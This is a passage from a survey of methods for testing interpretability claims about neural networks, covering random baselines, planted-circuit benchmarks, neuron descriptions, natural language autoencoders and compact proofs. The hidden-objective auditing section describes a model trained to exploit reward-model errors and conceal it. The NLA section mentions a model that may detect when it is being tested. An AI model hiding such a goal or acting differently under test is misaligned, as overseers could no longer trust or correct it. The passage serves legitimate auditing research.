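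Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a similar check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then wrote a description of each feature from text that activated it. To score each description, they showed a language model passages with certain tokens marked and asked whether those tokens had activated the feature.

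In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control where every token received a new random vector each time it appeared. A random network does not scramble its input that much, so an SAE can still find a feature that responds to a single word, and a description such as "the word 'because'" will be accurate.

Heap and colleagues allow that SAEs may find something of interest in trained networks. When they measured how many different tokens each feature responded to, features in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while those in the random models did not. The usual scores did not reflect this difference. The gap between trained and random scores was also wider in the smaller models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found that such scores could be used to distinguish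 the two.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random. In one version, the directions that stand for features were random and fixed. In another, they could move a limited distance from their random starting points. In a third, the inputs that activate each feature were largely fixed at random.

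| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making precise edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results count against the measures, but they don't show that ordinary SAE features are random, because every partly random SAE still learned something. A fixed direction can be useful if the SAE learns when to apply it. The directions that weren't fixed had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. Within that limit, a direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with another at right angles to its start, so it could move a long way towards a real feature.

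### A p-value from random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for results that would look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on a BERT model with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe did better than guessing. A standard correction for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because random layers preserve information about the words, and a word like "awful" is strong evidence of a negative review.

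The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. The researcher makes *B* copies of the network with random weights, applies the whole method to each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) ÷ (*B* + 1)

Suppose a probe scores 80% on the trained network and the researcher makes 20 random copies. If one copy also reaches 80%, p is 2 ÷ 21, or 0.095. If none does, p is 1 ÷ 21, or 0.048. This is the smallest possible value with 20 copies, because a trained network no different from the random ones would still have a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest. With *B* copies, the minimum is 1 ÷ (*B* + 1), which is about 0.01 for 100 copies.

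Testing several layers requires more random networks. A simple correction keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5% across 12 layers by requiring a p-value of at most 0.05 ÷ 12, or about 0.0042, for each layer. A p-value that low is possible only with at least 239 random networks.

With 100 random networks, this test changed the conclusions of some standard probing experiments. Every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of reviews much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than its random counterparts. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better than their random counterparts. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the vectors for the individual words.

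The null model has to suit the question. In a third experiment, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers randomised the layers of a small Pythia model but kept its trained word vectors. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and after the random layers the figure fell to about 38%. The trained layers did better, and clearly better near the end of the model, which is evidence that they add geographical information beyond what the word vectors contain.

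A higher score on a trained network than on random ones shows that the score depends on something the network learned, but not that the explanation is right. As with the criteria for circuits, a researcher could pass this test and still mislabel every part of the mechanism.

### Systems whose workings people already know

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip at every level, including how it fetches and carries out instructions, how its registers store numbers and its adders add them, and how transistors make up those parts. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would recover anything like this explanation.

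"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed each of a chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. The remaining 385 each mattered to only one or two games. These transistors perform simple functions such as addition and are not specific to Donkey Kong, but a researcher might conclude from the results that one of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor".

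Other methods also gave misleading results. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. An analysis that reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals found the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both are real, but they explain little about how the chip computes.

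The games were a difficult test because each uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording accept that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one operation. Interpretability researchers can usually get closer to that condition by studying a narrow task, such as choosing a name, so their results may be better. But the study shows that a method can produce many true statements about a system without explaining it.

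Researchers can also build neural networks whose mechanisms they know in advance. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know what each part does. Several of the circuit tests above used transformers compiled with Tracr. However, most of the weights and activations in these networks are zero, and their features are not in superposition, so a method that succeeds on them could still fail on an ordinary network.

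Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make the networks more realistic while keeping the known answer. Their collection, *InterpBench*, now has 86 small transformers, each trained to contain a particular circuit. The researchers assign each role in the circuit to particular attention heads and MLPs. During training, they swap the activations of those parts between inputs and reward the network for giving the output the planned algorithm predicts.

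That training alone still allows parts outside the planned circuit to help produce the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the activations of those parts, and penalise the network if its output changes. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary transformer than compiled weights do.

They used 16 of these networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC clearly beat the version of subnetwork probing that selects whole components. An earlier comparison, on circuits that people had found by hand, had left it unclear which of the two was better. A fast approximation to activation patching did badly, but a refined version of that approximation came close to ACDC.

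These scores measure how well a method finds the right components, not whether anyone can say what those components do. The known answers also depend on interchange interventions, so they have the same limits as those tests. Each network performs only one task and has too few features for superposition to matter, which makes the collection a poor test of SAEs.

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 feature directions, on average, from a list of 3,200. They gave each SAE the right dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

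The task was possible, since the fourth type recovered 99.9% of the features when all of them were equally common. The other three types still found almost none. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a network's features, even when those features exist in exactly the form that SAEs assume.

### Finding a hidden objective

The planted answer can also be a goal. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without revealing its objective or training.

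Three teams, which had access to the model's weights and training data, found the objective. Their methods included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour and searches through the data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

The successful teams learned that the model's objective was to produce answers that a flawed scoring system would rate highly. Someone who knows this can predict how the model will behave in untested situations. In Marr's terms, this is understanding at the computational level, because it concerns the model's goal. It falls short of understanding the mechanism, because it leaves open how the network represents what the scoring system rewards and how this affects its answers. A team could even find the objective by reading the training data, without examining the network.

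The game was a good test of whether auditors could find a real problem. The organisers could also include ordinary models with no planted objective as a null, to measure how often auditors report a problem that doesn't exist.

### Predicting when a neuron will activate

The correct explanation of most real networks isn't known, but researchers can still test whether a proposed explanation predicts something new. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) did this for single neurons in GPT-2 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They gave GPT-4 some text together with a neuron's activations and asked it to describe what the neuron responds to. A language model then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The researchers scored these predictions against the real activations, with a score of roughly 1 for perfect predictions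 and 0 for useless ones.

OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the model, according to its *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports an average score of only 0.147 for neurons in layer 10 and a sharp drop in scores in larger models. A low score may mean that GPT-4 missed the pattern, or that the neuron responds to several unrelated things and has no short description. Poor descriptions certainly caused some of the low scores, because OpenAI could raise scores by asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its answer.

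High scores can also mislead. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) interpret a description as the claim that a neuron activates on all text about a concept and on no other text. If the description is "days of the week", the neuron should respond to "Tuesday" in any sentence and not to "March". A description based on the strongest activations can overlook text about the concept that doesn't activate the neuron and other text that does.

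Huang and colleagues also test whether the neuron affects how the model uses the concept. If a neuron represents the day of the week, swapping its activation between a sentence about Monday and one about Friday should change an answer that depends on the day. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no such effect. The lack of an effect is weaker evidence against the descriptions than the error rates, because a model may spread a concept over many neurons. Changing one neuron would then make little difference even if its description were right.

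What a neuron appears to respond to can also depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron whose strongest activations in one dataset came from sentences that seemed to be about song titles, but the pattern was different in other datasets. The paper recommends testing a description on several datasets, since the top examples from any one of them may share a feature that is irrelevant to the neuron.

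*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this could matter in practice. Suppose a translation model uses the masculine form for "doctor" in Spanish, and researchers find a neuron that causes this. If every doctor in their examples is a man and every man is a doctor, they can't tell whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. Only a response to doctors would be evidence of bias. A sentence about a male nurse would help distinguish the two, but more examples like the original ones would not.

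### Translating activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a whole activation vector instead of a single neuron. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a vector in place of a word and writes a few short phrases about it. The reconstructor reads the phrases and tries to reproduce the vector. If *h* is the original and *ĥ* the reconstruction, training tries to minimise the squared distance between them:

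‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, an explanation of an activation is good if the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it. NLAs for three Claude models captured about 60–80% of the variation in the activations. But an explanation can allow accurate reconstruction without being readable. To keep the explanations readable, the researchers first trained the verbaliser, which writes them, on Claude-written summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and later penalised it for departing from that style.

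In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that this kind of training rewards text that identifies an activation, whether or not the text explains what the activation does. For example, the verbaliser might write that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, replacing the second with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, could leave the score almost unchanged.

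An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offers some support for this. They removed individual claims about the input text from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, removing true claims made it worse than removing false ones did, but removing false claims related to the text also had more effect than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld think this suggests that the reconstructor responds more to closeness in meaning than to truth. The rate of invented details also stayed about the same during training. But the trends were noisy, and the experiment did not cover claims about what an activation does.

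Šekrst and Geld therefore propose an independence condition. A check on an explanation must be able to refute it, and the verbaliser must have had no chance to adapt to the check during training. Their example is an earlier Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers had found a feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, as the explanation predicted. This prediction would probably have failed if the feature had not represented the state.

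Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did look for independent evidence for NLA explanations. In one case, explanations suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. In another case, explanations suggested that the model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, reconstructed activations from both versions and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

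NLAs have also passed a test with a known answer. An automated auditor using an NLA identified the cause of the auditing-game model's behaviour without access to the training data, which auditors using earlier tools such as SAEs had needed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA explanations for recurring themes and checking any hypothesis by other means, which is much more modest than treating each sentence as a report of what the model thinks.

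Šekrst and Geld respond that the advice is hardest to follow where it matters most, because nobody already knows what hidden objectives a released model has. Their example is explanations that suggest a model detects that it is being tested. More realistic prompts reduced such explanations, as expected, but they would also have reduced the activity of a state that only tracks how artificial a prompt looks.

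This objection is right about that experiment but too pessimistic about the alternatives. The Dallas experiment needed only a prediction that could fail, not an answer key. To separate the two interpretations, researchers could use a realistic prompt that tells the model it is taking a test. The state should respond if it represents being tested, but not if it tracks artificiality.

Šekrst and Geld also suggest a quick check based on the "mouse" experiment. A researcher edits the part of an explanation that describes what an activation does, and marks that part as unverified if the reconstruction doesn't change. If it does change, the researcher steers the model with the difference and checks whether the model's behavior matches the edited text. This second step is weaker than it looks, because the difference may simply carry the meaning of the new words, so that the model responds as it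 would if they were in its prompt. Šekrst and Geld raise the same problem about another NLA experiment.

Testing the verbaliser on a random network would provide a useful null model. Activations in a random network still contain information about the input words, and a verbaliser that has learned to summarise text might turn that information into convincing stories about plans and beliefs. If it did, similar stories about a trained network would need much stronger evidence.

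### Deciding in advance what would count against a claim

Lee and colleagues want claims about mechanisms to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They think that many current claims fall short, because changing a feature often affects several behaviours, has different effects on similar inputs, or works no better than changing some other feature. Eftekharizadeh turns the demand for falsifiability into a procedure. Each positive result needs a control that resembles the original experiment as closely as possible but lacks the specific information in question. The evidence for the claim is then

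specific effect = effect of the intervention − effect of the control

The table applies this to the earlier example of models that followed a false tip and then explained their answers.

| Claim | Evidence usually offered | Result that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain components carry the tip into the explanation | They account for most of the tip's effect | Similar components, chosen at random, account for as much |
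| Information about the tip passes from the answer to the explanation | Copying activations from one to the other changes the explanation | Activations from a run with a different tip change it equally |
| The model uses a particular direction for the tip | Editing along the direction has an effect | A direction fitted to scrambled labels has an equal effect |

In one model, copying activations from the run that produced the answer changed the measure of the explanation by 0.194. The second control, which copied activations from a run with a different tip, changed it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, whatever tip that run contained. Without this control, the first result might have looked like evidence that the model was using the tip again.

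Eftekharizadeh chose the layer for each edit before seeing whether editing there worked, and analysed the final test data only once. This prevents a researcher from trying many layers and reporting the best one. To pass, an effect had to be clearly different from zero, and the control's effect had to be reliably less than half as large.

Under the standard, a failed test leaves a claim "not established" rather than refuted, and a pass is necessary but may not be enough. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the edits based on the tip differed in size from the control edits, so part of the apparent effect may have come from larger edits.

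*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its own similar standard, since such work is meant to generate hypotheses. That seems sensible for NLAs and SAEs, which are often most useful for suggesting what to test. To present the result as a finding, a researcher would then have to name a test that it could fail. The researcher could choose an easy test, but others can check how easy it is by applying it to a deliberately wrong explanation of a network with a planted circuit.

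## Proof length as a measure of understanding

Most of the tests described so far check an explanation on only a sample of inputs or interventions, so it could still fail on the rest. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposed a test that covers every input. Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every possible input and counting the right answers. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly as much with far less computation, just as someone who knows that even numbers end in an even digit can tell whether a number is even without dividing it by two.

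### Turning an explanation into a proof

The proofs establish a lower bound *b* on a network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues judge them on two measures:

tightness = *b* ÷ true accuracy

length = number of arithmetic operations needed to calculate *b*

The number of operations is a proxy for the length of the written proof, because nearly all of the proof would be a record of the calculation. The rest is a mathematical argument that the calculation can never give a bound above the true accuracy.

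A proof that runs the network on every input has a tightness of 1 but is extremely long. The statement "the accuracy is at least 0%" needs no calculation but has a tightness of 0. Between these extremes, shorter proofs usually give looser bounds. One explanation is better than another if it allows a tighter bound with a proof of the same length, or the same bound with a shorter proof.

The bound holds even if the explanation is false, because the calculation uses the network's real weights and assumes the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. This worst-case assumption is in effect an ablation that uses the most damaging replacement values. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend the method for assessing an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

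### Finding the largest of K numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read K numbers and return the largest. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The numbers run from 0 to 63, so with K = 4 there are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. The models are right 99.92% of the time on average.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 50 gets about 3.4 times as much as 49 and about 41 times as much as 47. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

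The first reduction is possible because the attention head's output is a weighted average of contributions from the numbers in the input. Take the input 12, 31, 50, 20. If the model returns 50 whenever the first three places contain 50 and otherwise only 12s, and whenever they contain 50 and otherwise only 31s, then it must also return 50 for this input. The proof therefore needs to cover only inputs with at most three different values: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of these values, and the proof assumes the worst order for each.

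A second way to shorten the proof depends on what the head has learned. Numbers well below the largest get so little attention that the proof can treat each of them as the most harmful one. It then only has to check pairs of largest and last numbers, of which there are at most 64², or 4,096. However, it counts inputs in which another number comes too close to the largest as errors, even if the model gets them right.

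| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different values | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all distant numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also avoid calculating the full table of attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% |

The last step saves little in a model this small but would save more with a larger vocabulary. For K = 20, checking every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, but the proof based on three different values took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

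Gross and colleagues tried 102 versions of the proof. They measured how much understanding each one used by counting the separate values that had to be looked up because the explanation did not supply them. Checking every input treats the model as a table with 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or about a billion values. The proofs that treat distant numbers alike leave about 8,000 values to look up. In general, shorter proofs left fewer values unexplained.

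More faithful explanations also gave tighter bounds. Some of the proofs assume that a single pattern accounts for the attention scores, and these gave tighter bounds on models where this was closer to true. Across all the proofs, however, those that used more understanding gave looser bounds, because they also compressed the model more. The tightness of a bound is therefore a fair measure of faithfulness only among proofs of similar length.

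The largest reduction in the table, a factor of about four million, relies mainly on a property of all one-layer attention-only models. Proof length therefore reflects knowledge of a network's design as well as of what it has learned.

### Why small errors add up

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices (tables of numbers). To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues described the main patterns in each matrix and treated the rest as error. In one model, these errors could change the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. This is small, since raising an input number by one adds about 7 to its attention score.

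But finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, which the short proof is meant to avoid. A quick measure of the size of the four error matrices gives a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10. The proof doesn't establish how the errors combine, so it has to allow for all of them reinforcing one another. Multiplying the sizes gives a bound of 2,732 on the change, far more than the difference in attention between 0 and 63, so the proof can't rule out that the head ignores the largest number.

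More careful methods lowered the bound to 5.67 but required doing some of the multiplication. A version of the same methods that used less computation gave a bound of 97. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors in a network don't build up. If so, even someone who understood everything important about a network might be unable to prove much about it. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior, which would be less certain but might be achievable.

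### Clocks and pizzas

Networks that learn arithmetic were a harder test of the method because researchers had already published conflicting accounts of how they work. The first networks researchers explained do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers that wrap around at 113. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. More exactly, it represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is a multiple of 2π/113, and combines the two numbers using the identity

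cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

and the matching one for sines. Each possible answer *c* then gets the score

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

which is highest when *c* is the right answer. For any one value of *w*, some wrong answers score almost as high, so the network adds the scores for five values of *w*.

The evidence was strong by the tests then in use. The weights and activations were periodic, the formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and the neurons computed the products that the identity requires. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. Such networks first memorise their training examples, then much later and quite suddenly begin to get new sums right. Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to show that the algorithm forms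 gradually before this sudden improvement.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then showed that similar networks can use another algorithm. They call the one above the clock. In the pizza algorithm, the numbers also lie on a circle, but the network finds the midpoint between the two inputs and works out which slice of the circle it falls in. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 all make 4, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. The score is

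|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The first factor is zero when the inputs are opposite each other. For example, 11 + 5 and 1 + 7 have different answers, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles, each with different numbers opposite each other.

Both algorithms produce periodic weights, so the periodicity Nanda and colleagues observed does not show which one a network uses. Zhong and colleagues instead checked whether the score for the right answer depends on the distance between the inputs. It did in a transformer with fixed attention, but much less in an ordinary one. When they isolated single circles in the transformer with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores. The clock formula still explained 75%, so a wrong explanation can fit rather well. The clock algorithm still describes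 ordinary transformers like the one Nanda and colleagues studied well, but it does not describe modular addition in every network.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more abstract algorithm that covers the different accounts. If it is right, the clock and pizza mechanisms differ at one level of description but are the same at a higher one.

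The right description can also be hard to recognise. Networks that multiply numbers with wrap-around seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing multiplication with a tool designed for addition. Writing each number as a power of the same base turns multiplication into adding exponents. When numbers wrap around at 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Described this way, the network uses few frequencies and its algorithm reduces to addition.

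### Two accounts of the same networks

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the clock to other group operations. A group is, roughly, a set of actions that someone can perform one after another and undo. The paper's main example was the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, *a* and *b*, and has to output the single rearrangement with the same effect as both together.

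They proposed that the network represents each rearrangement by a matrix ρ, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. It then gives each possible answer *c* the score

trace of ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*)⁻¹

where the trace is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. This is highest when *c* is right. The clock is a special case in which the matrices rotate a circle. The predicted scores explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. Ablating the parts that the account called essential destroyed performance, while ablating the parts it called noise did no harm.

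In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues studied the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found that each neuron treats families of rearrangements alike. One family might be all the rearrangements that move the second object to fourth place. The neuron stays close to zero when the combined rearrangement belongs to that family, and otherwise raises the scores of answers outside it. Their causal interventions gave results consistent with this account.

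Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. A rearrangement of four objects can be represented as a rearrangement of the corners of a tetrahedron. For five objects, the equivalent shape has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and Wu and colleagues found such points in the weights. The neurons correspond to the 25 pairs of these points. Together, the neurons give each answer a score that depends only on how it differs from the right one.

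In an ideal version of the network, all 14,400 possible inputs therefore behave in the same way, and it is enough to check one. To apply this to a real network, Wu and colleagues used its weights to build the ideal version. They then calculated the most by which the two networks' scores could differ. The real network must be right on an input if

lead of the right answer in the ideal network > largest possible loss of that lead in the real network

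If the correct answer leads by 10 and imperfections can reduce that lead by at most 6, the model's output is guaranteed to be correct. If they could reduce it by 12, the proof counts the input as wrong.

Across 100 networks, this took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to check every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but nothing for roughly half. Many of those turned out to differ from the explanation, for example because some of the 25 pairs were missing, so the failed proofs had identified networks that Wu and colleagues did not yet understand.

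A proof based on the families of rearrangements that Stander and colleagues described gave no guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues could not derive a useful bound from Chughtai and colleagues' account either, because it did not explain how neurons multiply the matrices. Both accounts described individual neurons correctly but did not explain how the neurons work together. Every network Wu and colleagues examined had both the matrices and the families that the earlier accounts described.

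The new account also explains why networks learn one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The common type needs at least 25 neurons, while the rare type needs at least 100.

Stander and colleagues' interventions had not exposed the gap. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not work in the proposed way, the results again favored that explanation. They conclude that an intervention can be strong evidence against an explanation but is weaker evidence for one, whereas a proof can be strong evidence for an explanation but is weaker evidence against one. A tight bound is hard to obtain without a good explanation, but a loose bound may only mean that the researcher made too many worst-case assumptions when turning a reasonable explanation into a proof.

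### Proofs without insight

A proof of accuracy requires a formal definition of a right answer, which exists for arithmetic but not for most of what people ask language models to do. Even with such a definition, people may learn little from a proof. Gross and colleagues admit that theirs led to no qualitatively new insights. One step relies on the fact that a single pattern dominates the attention scores. People can understand how the head finds the largest number by noticing that this pattern rises steadily with the size of the number, but the step works even if nobody notices. Gross and colleagues therefore do not expect an automated search for short proofs to reveal this trend.

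Suppose a program found a short proof that nobody could follow. People would know that the network is accurate and that some regularity in its weights makes the proof possible, but they wouldn't know what the regularity is. If understanding requires a person to grasp an explanation, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold, nobody would understand the network. Nobody reads the millions of operations in Gross and colleagues' proofs either, but people can follow the reasoning behind them. Someone who follows it can predict, for example, that the model will find 50 and 49 harder to tell apart than 50 and 40. Whether a machine-found proof provides understanding depends on whether people can learn to make such predictions from it.

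### Larger models

Gross and colleagues leave open whether their approach can scale, and argue that the difficulty of writing proofs reflects gaps in understanding. Researchers also had to write the proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this using a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses one set of features to reconstruct activations at many layers. The proof follows the error from layer to layer:

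error after a layer ≤ *K* × error before it + new error

where *K* is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. Suppose *K* is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.1. After ten layers, the bound on the error is 102.3, even if the real errors mostly cancel out.

Part of the new error arises because the proof includes only the strongest feature at each neuron, even when several features affect it. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of the total at a neuron. Penalising overlap between features during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. In one layer of a small model that writes stories, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance when the crosscoder was trained with this penalty, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The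 proofs can now give informative bounds for a single MLP layer, but they still provide no guarantees about a whole model.

### Certificates for narrower claims

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, obtain guarantees for much larger models by proving less. They test specific claims about mechanisms and accept a small, known risk of error. A typical claim is that some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer to a task. They test this with interchange interventions, checking whether the answer changes as predicted on more than 90% of prompts.

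A certificate is a rule for when to stop experimenting and accept the claim. It must accept a false claim with a probability of at most α, which is often 5%. The cost is the number of interventions:

average number of interventions ≥ log(1/α) ÷ *D*

Here *D* measures how well each intervention distinguishes the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. If a set of heads succeeds on 95% of prompts and the threshold is 90%, *D* is about 0.017, so a certificate with α = 5% needs at least 180 interventions on average. If the set succeeds on 92.5%, it needs about 800. Halving the gap between the success rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed.

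If *D* is zero, no number of experiments is enough. He and colleagues constructed two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that respond identically to every input after a given delay, so comparing those responses cannot show which network is which. Recording one internal unit, however, gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, the researchers certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested. Each certificate took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, and the number was within the range predicted beforehand in 89% of cases. The usual practice of estimating success from a batch of prompts was much less reliable. When the researchers used estimates from 100 prompts in tests on GPT-2 models, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time.

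Certifying that no smaller set of heads would suffice takes far more work. Ruling out every single head took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000. The size of the smallest set can also vary between networks that perform about equally well. In ten training runs of a Pythia model that differed only in their random seed, the smallest set found for completing a sentence with the right name ranged from one head to five.

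These certificates answer the objection about scale only for claims about which parts matter. For example, in each of five models, fewer than about 200 queries were enough to certify that removing one direction from the activations stops the model from refusing in more than 90% of cases where the request is harmful. Like a successful steering vector, such a certificate does not explain the mechanism of refusal.

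A certificate also applies only to the claim as stated, including the task, the type of intervention and the threshold. Mahale compared statements about the name circuit produced with different settings. The measure of success was the most influential choice, but even among pairs that shared it, 59.4% disagreed. Two analysts who tested different claims could therefore each obtain a valid certificate and still describe the same model differently.

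## How much of a whole network can be understood

Nearly all the explanations described so far concern a single behaviour, such as choosing a name or finding the largest number. A language model can do a vast number of other things, so a researcher who has explained ten of its behaviours may still know very little about the model. Coverage is the share of a network for which an explanation holds up. Researchers can measure it in at least three ways:

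- by **behaviours**: the share of tasks or prompts that someone can explain
- by **components**: the share of neurons, heads or features whose role someone can describe correctly
- by **performance**: how well the network still performs when researchers keep only the parts they can explain, or replace real activations with the ones their explanation predicts

The three measures can give different results. Suppose researchers can describe 900 of a network's 1,000 neurons, but the network's performance depends mostly on the other 100. Coverage is 90% by components but may be close to zero by performance.

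Performance usually means loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next token. Researchers often report how much of the loss an explanation "recovers":

share recovered = (loss after ablation − loss with the explanation) ÷ (loss after ablation − original loss)

Suppose a model's loss is 2.0. Ablating the activations at one layer raises it to 10.0, and replacing them with an SAE's reconstruction raises it to 2.4. The SAE recovers 95% of the loss, but ablating a whole layer is so destructive that almost any replacement looks good by comparison. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, instead asked how much computing power it would take to train a model with the higher loss. He estimated that a model with one SAE inserted usually predicts text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda replied that the conversion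 is difficult because it requires a good estimate of how loss falls with training. Bushnaq's estimate is also two years old and covers only one layer. To study a circuit of SAE features, researchers have to insert SAEs at several layers, which may raise the loss further.

### What circuit tracing covers

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, is meant to explain how a large model answers almost any prompt. Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. It reads the input to each MLP and uses a few features to predict the output of that MLP and all later ones. They then draw a graph for a given prompt, showing which features influenced which others and how they led to the answer. The experiment that replaced Texas with California came from this work.

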